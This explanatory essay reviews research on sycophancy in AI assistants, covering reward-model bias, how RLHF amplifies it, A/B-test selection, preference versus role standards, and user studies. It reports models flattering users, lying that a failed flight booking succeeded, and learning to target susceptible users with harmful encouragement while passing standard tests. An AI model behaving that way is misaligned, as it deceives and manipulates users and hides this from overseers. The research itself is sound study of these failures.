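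Sharma and colleagues created such conflicts with 266 common misconceptions, including the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the facts usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Paid raters also tended to prefer explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters didn't hold these beliefs themselves, which should have made it easier for them to accept a correction.

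The researchers then instructed a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception, and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. This selection made the answers more truthful overall. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% under an ideal scorer that always ranked truthful answers first. So for many of these misconceptions, the model had written a truthful answer, but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

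As Claude 2 was trained on human preferences, it became more sycophantic in two ways. It more often slanted its feedback on an argument toward the user's opinion of it, and it more often repeated the user's mistakes. But the model was already sycophantic before this stage began, so preference votes can't be the only cause.

### How training amplifies a bias

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on a reward makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the answers that a base model, meaning the model before this training, gives to a prompt containing a false belief. Training trades a higher reward against drift from the base model, and the ideal result is:

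new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β is the optimization pressure, and a higher β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the base model. Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the founder of the meal-kit company believes that it makes money on each customer. The base model agrees in 30% of its answers and corrects the founder in the other 70%. The reward model scores agreeing answers 1 and correcting answers 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap of 0.5 means that raters would choose agreement about 62% of the time, which is a modest bias. At β = 2, the calculation is:

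weight of agreeing answers = 0.3 × e^(2 × 1) = 2.22

weight of correcting answers = 0.7 × e^(2 × 0.5) = 1.90

new share of agreeing answers = 2.22 / (2.22 + 1.90) = 54%

Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × gap in reward), so multiplying the original odds by this factor is a quicker way to get the same result. The table applies this shortcut to other cases.

| Agreeing answers before training | Higher-scoring answers | Agreeing at β = 2 | Agreeing at β = 4 | Agreeing at β = 10 |
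|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Agreeing, by 0.5 | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | Agreeing, by 0.5 | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 30% | Correcting, by 0.5 | 14% | 5.5% | 0.3% |

In the first row, raters who favor agreement 62% of the time end up with a model that agrees 98% of the time, which none of them asked for. Each vote records a mild preference between two answers, and strong training turns that preference into a near-certainty.

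The second row describes a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. It rarely agrees with the user's mistake before training, so at β = 2 its agreement rises by less than two points, compared with 24 in the first row. Shapira and colleagues conclude that such confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. That is right for moderate pressure, but at β = 10 even this model would agree most of the time. Only a model that never agreed before training would be completely safe. This suggests that sycophancy should grow fastest on questions where the model was unsure before training. A model that can do the founder's arithmetic is less likely to learn to agree that $40 covers $60 than to agree that customers will love the food.

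In the third row, the same training makes the model less sycophantic because raters prefer the correction. Optimization amplifies any bias in the reward, whether toward sycophancy or away from it.

Shapira and colleagues also prove a general version for answers with many different scores:

change in agreement = Cov(agreement, e^(β × reward)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the base model's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers tend to have higher weights than the rest. In the first row at β = 2, it is 0.98, and dividing it by Z (4.12) gives 0.24, the rise from 30% to 54%. Sycophancy increases exactly when the covariance is positive on average over the prompts.

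The formula holds for any feature of an answer, including its length or use of emojis. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also starts from the premise that a reward model can absorb raters' biases and training can then amplify them.

When β is small, e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and only the average scores matter. If p is the share of agreeing answers before training:

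change in agreement ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers)

With p = 0.3, a gap of 0.5 and β = 0.1, agreement rises by about one percentage point. When optimization is weak, a developer can therefore predict the direction of drift by checking which group has the higher average score.

### Which votes create the gap

Raters create this gap when they choose between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or two correcting ones, don't affect it. Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic, B, in three steps:

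1. Take every pair that contains one agreeing and one correcting answer.
2. For each pair, find the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the agreeing answer.
3. Average these numbers, giving more weight to answers that the base model writes more often.

If raters choose agreement 62% of the time in every pair, B is about 0.5. When the votes fit the Bradley-Terry formula, B equals the gap between the two groups' average scores. Otherwise, the average score is guaranteed to be higher for agreement only if B is large compared with the reward model's errors.

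B can be negative even if agreeing answers win most of the votes. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers flatter the founder subtly and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so gushing that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of the votes, but their log odds of winning are 0.41 for each subtle answer and −4.60 for the gushing one, which average to −0.09 across all ten. Very light training, with β below about 0.1, would therefore make the model slightly less sycophantic.

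If 30% of answers agreed at first, stronger training (β = 2) would instead raise that share to 46%, because it would almost eliminate the gushing answers and multiply the subtle ones. A developer who checked only the average scores would expect less flattery but get more of the kind that is harder to notice. Shapira and colleagues show that the reverse can also happen. If agreeing answers score higher on average but a few exceptional corrections score highest, strong enough training will favor the corrections.

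### An experiment with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first reply. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to correct any mistake. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all 128.

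Reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting answers on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and favored correction on the rest. The share favoring agreement was similar for models from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?"

Next, the researchers tested whether this tilt predicted the effect of optimization. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N means more optimization pressure. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on prompts where it favored correction. This result is partly to be expected, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But the selected answers came from a different model than the answers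 used to measure the tilt, so the tilt wasn't specific to one set of answers. An RLHF-trained version of the model that wrote the selected answers was also more sycophantic than the version it was trained from.

The two sets of instructions may have changed the answers' style as well as their content. Supportive answers may have sounded more confident or cheerful, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment, so tone may account for some of the measured tilt. The large private reward models in commercial assistants could also behave differently.

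*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Quan Cheng, 2026) goes further and argues that sycophancy is a structural feature of training on what people prefer, which no amount of preference data can remove. He would train models mainly on what people reject, such as factual errors and safety violations. The best-of-N results count against this diagnosis, because optimization reduced sycophancy wherever the reward favored correction. His proposal depends on who does the rejecting. A fact-checker can reject an answer because it is false, but a founder can give a thumbs-down to an accurate answer because it is discouraging.

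Shapira and colleagues propose the smaller change of subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps a model from becoming more sycophantic than it was before training. In the meal-kit example it is 0.5, which cancels the gap and leaves agreement at 30%. They haven't tested this penalty in training, though earlier researchers reduced sycophancy with a similar one. The method requires a way to detect agreement and identify false beliefs. A developer who uses it is therefore already correcting the votes by an independent criterion, factual truth.

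### Whether it matters who rates

The theory doesn't explain why raters would favor agreement. A rater may find a supportive answer kinder to the user, or may share the user's mistake and so prefer an answer that agrees with it.

If the second explanation matters, bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because they always share the beliefs in those questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings from other people.

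The evidence is limited. Sharma and colleagues found that raters who had chatted with the model themselves tended to prefer answers that matched their beliefs, as the conjecture would predict, but the study had no comparison group of separate raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, paid workers playing the user leaned toward validation about as much as real users did. A direct test would have both the user and a stranger rate the same pairs of answers, train one reward model on each set of ratings, and compare how strongly each model favors validation.

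Developers have been moving toward users' own ratings. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive told staff in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback from users rather than evaluations by professionals. According to the same Wall Street Journal story, ChatGPT showed users head-to-head comparisons millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the results. Someone who worked on the model described the effect on daily active users as a "wow" bump. Yet early versions trained heavily on these signals hardly improved on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. Users may have been responding to real improvements that those tests don't measure, such as clearer explanations. But under training, approval stopped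 tracking measured ability, as Goodhart's law would predict.

### Training that targets a susceptible minority

A model that learns from users' ratings can also adapt to the particular person who will rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small Llama model, which already had safety training, and trained it over several rounds on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. These simulated users discussed personal problems, asked for advice, raised political questions, or tried to book things such as flights.

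When all the simulated users rewarded bad behavior, the model learned it within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, for example, the tool returned an error that users couldn't see. They tended to rate the model poorly when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the personal conversations susceptible, meaning they would approve of harmful encouragement. The model still learned to recognize these users from cues in the conversation, and it gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Shapira and colleagues' formula helps explain this because it applies to each prompt separately. If a prompt shows that the user is easily led, the reward can favor manipulation on that prompt and honesty on all the others.

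When 2% of users are susceptible, average approval would hardly show the problem, since it would rise by only two percentage points even if all of them went from disapproving to approving. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it either. The model trained with this share of susceptible users scored about the same on them as it had before training.

The researchers tried to prevent the behavior, with mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training material, reduced the harm only slightly but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped lying about the error and began to talk users out of booking.

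No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers designed the susceptible users to reward manipulation, so the results don't show how common such users are or how far a commercial assistant would go. They do show that a model can learn to manipulate even when very few users are susceptible. Williams and colleagues think paid raters are harder to exploit, because a model usually has no information about the rater and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. An assistant that remembers previous conversations has much more information about its user.

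### Selection through A/B tests

A developer can push a model toward winning users' approval without training it on approval. For example, a company might keep retention data out of training but release an update only if users in an A/B test come back at least as often as before. Updates that raise retention for any reason are released, and later updates build on them, so the effect can accumulate without anyone intending it, as in natural selection.

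Suppose each proposed update makes the assistant slightly more or slightly less likely to end its answers with an unneeded offer to do something else. The two kinds of update are equally common, but those that increase the habit pass the test 60% of the time and those that reduce it pass 40% of the time. Out of 50 proposals, the company will on average release 15 that increase the habit and 10 that reduce it. The assistant ends up five steps further toward the habit, though no engineer intended this.

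Other habits could spread in the same way. An assistant might avoid saying "I don't know" because the user might then try a competitor, recommend a paid upgrade when another company offers the feature for free, or encourage users to treat it as a friend. Updates that make an assistant more useful also raise retention, but they are usually harder to produce.

Each A/B test puts only weak selection pressure on a model. A pass-or-fail test provides one bit of information about an entire update, and choosing the best of eight versions provides at most three, whereas RLHF scores enormous numbers of individual answers. Such selection is therefore likely to matter only if a company runs many A/B tests, or if the candidate versions already differ a lot in how they hold users' attention.

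The GPT-4o update of April 2025 stood out from a handful of candidates partly because users were more likely to return to it daily, according to a news report quoted in the blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*. OpenAI was selecting for retention, but it had also trained the model on user feedback, so this case can't isolate the effect of the selection. More recent versions of ChatGPT wouldn't isolate it either. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads Altman once called dystopian*, citing The Information, reports signs that engagement measures were taking precedence in post-training itself, and describes ChatGPT's frequent follow-up suggestions as an engagement tactic.

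A developer could test the argument with its own records. It could write prompts that detect habits such as unneeded offers, false agreement and reluctance to mention competitors, then run them on every version that passed or failed an A/B test. If selection favors such habits, the versions that passed should show more of them, even among versions equally good at completing users' tasks.

An experiment would be more convincing. A company could start from one model and develop two lines of updates, training neither on user feedback. In the first line it would release the updates that raised retention, and in the second it would release the same number of updates, chosen at random. If the habits grew only in the first line, selecting for retention must have caused the growth. The company could add a third line, releasing the updates that helped users complete more tasks, to see whether selecting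 for task completion produced the same habits. Outsiders can run the prompts on public versions, but they can't see the versions that failed, so they would struggle to tell selection from a deliberate design choice.

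## The case for judging quality by standards other than preference

Some researchers think an assistant's answer is good if it meets the standards of the job the assistant is doing, just as doctors and teachers have to meet the standards of theirs. Users' preferences can help show whether an answer meets those standards, but they don't determine the standards. These researchers would therefore say that a developer who judges quality by preference is measuring the wrong thing, even if the users understood every answer, kept to the same choices for months, and voted only on models that nobody had trained on votes.

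*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) defends this view against what it calls the preferentist approach, which treats a person's values as a ranking of outcomes and an AI system's job as satisfying that ranking. The approach is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on giving AI systems human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

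### The reasons behind a preference

A preference is only a ranking of one option above another. The reasons for the ranking usually involve richer ideas, such as health, humor or helpfulness, which both describe and evaluate a thing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modeling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each standard that matters to them, weighs the standards against one another if they can, and then chooses. The founder of the meal-kit company might find the criticism more accurate and the praise more useful for a pitch, decide that the pitch matters more tonight, and vote for the praise. A developer who sees only the vote can't tell which kind of answer the founder will want next week when deciding whether to sign a lease.

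Sometimes people can't weigh the standards against one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may not prefer either option, yet still not be indifferent between them. If they were indifferent, a slightly higher salary abroad would be enough to make them move, and it probably wouldn't be. A reward model's scores can only rank one option above the other or rate them equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality.

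An assistant could instead satisfy the preferences people would have if they knew more and thought harder, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution. It works for a founder who would switch votes on learning about the $20 loss, but not for someone whose values change for reasons other than new information. A person may deliberately take up a new way of life, or stop wanting things that were never available to them. Their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones, so an assistant can't choose between them on that basis.

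None of this directly shows that an assistant should be judged by the standards of a role. Thoma also traces preferences to more basic desires, but she would correct a person's choice only by that person's own desires. A developer could similarly judge a response by the user's values instead of the user's vote, and use no other standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further because they think those values often conflict or don't cover the case, and an assistant then needs some other standard for how to help.

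### The standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would judge a system with a single task by the standards of that task. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, or that a wish in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best. It respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might try to talk an angry user out of hurting someone, and might refuse to help.

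Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train models on such standards but call them preferences. The contractors who rated answers for OpenAI in 2022 were judging how well each answer followed the instructions, not how much they would enjoy it as users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgment. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) accepts this interpretation and adds that the ratings don't update as users and the world change. The interpretation suits paid comparisons better than Arena votes or a thumbs-up in ChatGPT, where nobody tells users which standard to apply.

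The standards of a role can conflict with a wish that is both informed and stable. Suppose a school provides a chatbot as a physics tutor, and a student asks it for full solutions to her practice problems. She knows she would learn more by working through them herself, but she needs only a passing grade and wants the evening for music, and in ten years she will still think she was right. Giving her the solutions is the right response if quality means satisfying informed preferences, but a poor one by the standards of a tutor, whose job is to teach. A general-purpose assistant has a different job and could reasonably provide them.

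Many teachers would probably want the tutor to refuse. But they might want this for the sake of the school, or of an employer who will rely on her grade, and neither reason implies that refusing is better for her. If they say that she enrolled to learn, they are appealing to one of her preferences over another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish between judging something good of its kind and judging it good for the user as a whole. A developer that tests a model against the standards of its role can therefore claim that the model does its job well, but needs further evidence to claim that users benefit.

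### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish standards that reject pleasing the user as a goal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) defines helpfulness in terms of care for people's deeper interests and intentions. Under the constitution, Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People go back to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to.

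Anthropic's test for acceptable reliance is whether the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on Claude in that way. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can supply it. The situation is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

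Anthropic therefore combines several standards. Besides reflective endorsement, it considers the user's long-term wellbeing and what it calls humanity's accumulated wisdom, according to which flattery is corrosive and moralizing is disrespectful. It also gives weight to the user's judgment, out of respect for their autonomy. If a user wants Claude to fix a bug in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should try to do it the user's way. Anthropic also wants people to leave their conversations "feeling better off", but this is close to a satisfaction score, and the founder probably felt better off after reading the praise.

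OpenAI reorganized its current Model Spec, dated October 29, 2026, around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, according to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A year earlier, OpenAI had put helpfulness and freedom for users first among its general principles. Another of the five values is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Including these norms brings the Spec closer to the standards of a role.

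Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against two kinds of model. One "optimizes for immediate approval" and fails in situations that its users didn't anticipate. The other privately decides what someone "really" wants and substitutes its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI wants its model to consider how a user might respond if they had relevant information or more time to think. For example, the model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

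OpenAI's model can thus mainly prompt users to reflect, while Anthropic also lets Claude act on its own estimate of what a person would endorse on reflection. The approaches differ only in degree, since Anthropic also warns Claude not to assume too much about what users "really" want and tells it to ask when a request is ambiguous.

OpenAI's rules give users more say over flattery than its warning about approval might suggest. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users can explicitly ask the model to adopt a particular perspective, but that the model must not infer this wish merely from what it thinks they want to hear. The founder could therefore request a one-sided case for the meal-kit plan, but shouldn't get one just by sounding hopeful. In the February 2025 version of the rules, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*,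 the rule against sycophancy was a user-level rule, which users can explicitly override. If it still is, an informed user can switch it off. OpenAI has gone further on style, where it has removed most of its detailed guidance and now treats users' feedback and context as the evidence of how they want the model to write.

Both companies admit that their models don't fully live up to these documents. A developer can measure the shortfall without asking users whether they were pleased. Anthropic did this with a sample of 37,657 conversations in which people sought guidance about their lives. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), it found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships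 and 38% of those about spirituality. The last figure is hard to interpret because people don't agree on the merit of spiritual ideas. Claude may have flattered these users, or the standard may not suit the subject.

### Who sets the standards

Doctors' standards come from their profession, regulators and courts, and patients have had a long time to object to bad ones. An assistant's standards come mostly from the company that makes it. OpenAI sets limits in its Model Spec, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. Crooked Timber's *Nudge and Democracy* (2011) presents an objection to experts who steer people toward better choices, and it applies here too. If ordinary people can't comment on or correct the experts' prescriptions, the experts have no systematic way to detect their own errors.

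Checking that a model follows its standards doesn't solve this problem. Suppose doctors agreed that dying patients do best if nobody tells them they are dying. An inspector would find that the doctors followed this rule. To discover that the rule was wrong, someone would have to look at what happened to the patients (for example, whether they left their affairs in disorder) or listen to families who wished they had known.

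People who favor role standards can use both methods. They can also ask users about a rule instead of an answer. A founder who isn't looking at a compliment on the screen can consider whether assistants should point out losses that nobody asked about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. When judging harm, they would sometimes give priority to the people most exposed to it, partly because those people tend to know more about its effects.

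Current practice falls short of such a negotiation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) says that OpenAI develops the Spec in response to community feedback, but OpenAI still decides what to change. *Claude's AI Constitution Series* (Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues) recommends that Anthropic ground its undefined ethical terms in human rights law, which no AI company can rewrite. Human rights law could help with questions about discrimination or privacy, but it offers little guidance on how frankly to criticize a business plan.

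If a standard is justified because users would agree to it, preference may seem to be its foundation after all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow this interpretation. In one example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. They suggest giving copyright holders a veto and offer two justifications. One is that respect for people requires taking their claims to their work seriously. The other is that everyone would prefer to have the veto if they properly understood its benefits and drawbacks.

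The first justification doesn't depend on preference, but its supporters need an argument to offer anyone who rejects it. The second depends on people's preferences about a rule, including those of people who may never use the model, rather than on votes for particular answers. If 95 people out of 100 want the stories and the other five are authors who object, a developer that counts votes will supply the stories and one that respects the veto won't. A developer that accepted the second justification would therefore still be wrong to infer the standard from its users' votes.

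People's agreement with a standard may also be evidence for it without justifying it. Founders might endorse frankness in an adviser because it saves them from losses. Avoiding those losses would then justify the standard, and the founders' endorsement would be a sign that it works. This applies Hausman and McPherson's view of preferences as evidence to rules instead of choices.

### The "as judged by themselves" test

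The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tried to combine expert guidance with people's own judgment in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge steers people toward an option without removing the others, for example by enrolling employees in a retirement plan they are free to leave. Thaler and Sunstein said nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden, who doubts that people have hidden true preferences for experts to recover, objected that this test is clear only in the narrow range of cases where people admit to a problem with self-control.

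Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replied that the test works in many ordinary cases. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but sometimes forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders, and he is glad to get them. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and quits after seeing graphic images on cigarette packets. Both men wanted the result beforehand and approve of it afterward. Sunstein also thinks self-control problems are common, because 70% of about 200 people he surveyed online said they had one. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, pointed out that the survey question was itself a nudge, because it began by saying that many people believe they have such a problem.

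The test gives no single answer when people have no settled preference beforehand. In another of Sunstein's examples, Mary starts out in a cheap health plan with limited coverage and has no wish to switch, but she would have preferred an expensive plan with broader coverage if she had started out in that one. Thomas is unsure whether to have a risky operation. He will follow his doctor's advice, for or against, if the doctor stresses how much he could lose by doing otherwise, and he will think he chose well. Mary and Thomas judge themselves better off whichever way someone nudges them, so either nudge passes the test.

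Sunstein accepts this. He thinks that in such cases someone has to inquire directly into people's welfare or find out what informed people typically select when they make an active choice. But he argues that the test still rules out some nudges. Gretchen used to enjoy high-calorie meals at work, and now chooses salad because her employer made it the easiest food to reach. If she disliked the salad, the nudge would fail the test. She likes it, so the nudge passes. Sunstein admits that it may not be entirely comforting if a nudge can pass by changing what people like.

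Sugden answered that even approval after the nudge may not last. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. His judgment depends on how someone presents the choice, so it can't determine how they should present it.

Standards for AI assistants have the same difficulty if they depend on what users would endorse. Two founders with the same plan and temperament might use different assistants for a year, one encouraging and one critical, and each might come to believe that founders need the kind they used. If both still believe this after thinking it over, both forms of reliance pass Anthropic's test. As Sunstein would point out, the test still rules out an assistant whose user came to regret relying on it. To choose between the encouraging assistant and the critical one, a developer could compare what happened to the founders' companies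 and savings, which means judging by outcomes instead of preference. The developer could also show those results to founders who have tried both assistants and ask them to pick one. That would rely on preference again, and Sugden could ask who decided how to present the results.

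## Whether users can tell a better answer from a more agreeable one

People may choose an agreeable assistant because they think its advice is better, or because they enjoy it more and know that the advice is no better. To separate these explanations, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on users' opinions. Recent experiments have used outsiders' judgments, accuracy on factual questions, grades for finished writing, and the time a task took. In this section, quality means how well an answer does on the measure used in each experiment.

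### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants read one of four conflicts from Reddit and imagined themselves as the person who had posted it. Reddit users had judged that person to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. Some read an AI answer that took the poster's side, and others read one that agreed with the Reddit users. In the third experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the user's behavior as either justified or unjustified.

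The table shows how the average ratings of people who received agreement differed from those of people who received criticism.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −21% | −10% |
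| Rated quality of the answer | +9% | +15% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the agreeable AI more and were more inclined to use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement.

The first experiment also varied whether the answer sounded like a warm friend or a neutral machine. Tone didn't significantly affect participants' judgment of who was right or their willingness to repair the conflict. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the answers, although an AI had written them all. Participants rated the supposedly human answers higher in quality and trusted them more, but agreement swayed their judgment about as much either way. People can therefore think less of an adviser and still accept its judgment, so a low rating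 doesn't show that a user resisted its influence.

Not all of these results show that people preferred the worse answer. The imagined conflicts come closest, because Reddit's verdict provides an outside standard and participants preferred the answer that contradicted it. But there were only four, and the researchers chose ones on which GPT-4o had disagreed with Reddit, so the poster had a plausible case in each. For the live chats, they sought conflicts in which reasonable people could side with either party, and nobody judged who was right. A participant who had behaved well and talked to the critical chatbot received bad advice and was right to rate it lower.

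The critical chatbot was also biased. Its instructions, printed in an earlier version of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, told it to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments therefore compare support with blame, so they can't show how much of the gap came from each. The researchers left out a neutral version because readers often took neutral answers as agreement.

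*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which shares several authors with the *Science* paper, describes a later experiment that did include a neutral chatbot. In it, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either the neutral chatbot or a sycophantic one. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot hadn't made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame isn't the same measure as willingness to apologize, but the result suggests that some of the gap in the *Science* paper may have come from criticism making people more apologetic.

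### What the 49% figure means

The *Science* paper also measured how often 11 models took the user's side and reports that they did so "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats this as "49 percent more likely than a human". Both phrases describe a ratio, but the underlying figures are differences in percentage points.

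On general requests for advice, people approved of what the asker had done or planned in 39% of the answers that took a clear position, and the models in about 87%. The gap is 48 percentage points, which makes the models about 2.2 times as likely to approve. If they had been 49% more likely, their rate would have been only 58%.

A ratio can't be calculated for the other two datasets. One contained only Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was 0% by design, while the models approved in 51% of cases. The other contained statements about harmful actions and had no human answers for comparison. The models approved 47% of the time. The headline figure is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47, which is about 49.

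All of the advice figures leave out answers that neither explicitly approved nor disapproved, which were the majority for every model. If those answers are included, using counts from the earlier version of the paper, explicit approval made up about 12% of people's answers to requests for advice, 18% of Claude's and 39% of GPT-5's. Nine of the 11 models still approved more often than people did, and the other two approved about as often.

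### Feeling understood and getting useful advice

People can prefer an agreeable chatbot without misjudging its advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 54.6% of 500 people chose a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral and a challenging one, mostly because they felt it understood them. Neither the topic nor the order in which they tried the chatbots made a difference. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

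The researchers conclude that people didn't choose the sycophantic chatbot for the quality of its advice, but their data show only that these people were about as likely as those who chose the other chatbots to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Many of them may still have believed that they were getting the best advice as well as the most sympathy. If 40% of each group rated their choice the most useful, for example, that would be 109 of the 273 people who chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 91 people for the other two chatbots combined.

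In another experiment, the team asked about these qualities separately. After discussing a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, 391 people rated the support they had received. The sycophantic chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support, 0.73 higher for making people feel good about themselves, and 0.39 higher for giving them confidence about what to do next. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07, too small to distinguish from chance.

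Someone who wants sympathy after quarreling with a sister is not mistaken to choose the chatbot that offers it. Sympathy is a different good from advice, and the person can judge better than any outsider whether they received it. Similarly, participants in HUMAINE sometimes picked an overall winner that they had marked down in some respect.

The choice is a mistake if it rests on a false belief about the chatbot. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, reports on three experiments in which participants viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Similarly, when participants in the *Science* paper wrote down their impressions, 7% of those with the sycophantic AI called it objective or fair without prompting, about the same as the 8% who said this of the critical one. In the experiment that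 varied the stated source, agreement also had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective. These participants apparently didn't know that they should allow for the AI's tendency to take their side.

The choice is also a mistake if someone picks a chatbot for sympathy and then follows its advice as though they had picked it for its judgment. The May 2026 studies include a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, in which participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about possibly unwise things they were doing or considering, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Those with the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one did, and said they were more likely to act on its advice. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others.

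After three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot showed no more intellectual humility than those who used the neutral one and felt no better understood by other people. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with others. They rated their chatbot as more helpful, but the researchers measured no lasting benefit. But these measures don't show whether the advice turned out well, and a person who ended a bad friendship with the chatbot's encouragement may have been right to find it helpful.

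### Praise that people notice and agreement that they miss

People are better at spotting some kinds of sycophancy than others. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, assigned 224 people to chatbots that were either complimentary or neutral in tone, and that either moved toward the user's position or kept their own. When a complimentary chatbot moved toward their position, people found it less authentic and trusted it less, but when a neutral one did so, they found it more authentic and trusted it more.

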